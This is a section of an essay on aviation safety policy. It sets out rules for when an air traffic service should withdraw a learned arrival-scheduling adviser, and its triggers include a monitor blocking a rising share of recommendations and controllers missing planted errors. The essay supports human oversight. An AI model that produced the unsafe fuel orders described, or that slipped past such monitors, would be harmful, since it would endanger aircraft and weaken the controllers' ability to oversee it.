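### When to withdraw it

The failed attempt in El Dorado on 21 October was a warning. Work stopped, but the technician tried again three weeks later without knowing about the fault in the line. A rule against resuming work before someone has explained the failure might have prevented the ground stop.

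An adviser needs similar rules, and a shift supervisor should be able to switch it off without asking anyone. The service could require withdrawal if:

- the adviser recommends an order that would have run an aircraft out of fuel, even if the monitor or a controller stopped it
- its landing times miss the target in bad weather
- the monitor blocks a growing share of its recommendations and nobody can explain why
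- controllers' success at catching planted errors falls below the rate claimed in the safety argument

A new version of the learned model should also go back to running unseen, because the old version's record may not apply to it.

The service should write these rules down before launch, because once airlines have built their schedules around an adviser, managers will be under pressure to treat each bad result as an exception. Agencies do not always keep to their evaluation plans. The FAA, for example, expanded SMART before its planned evaluation had ended.

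Withdrawing the adviser also has risks if controllers have come to depend on it. Unless the fault is immediately dangerous, the service should switch the adviser off on a quiet day and reduce the number of arrivals until controllers are used to working without it.
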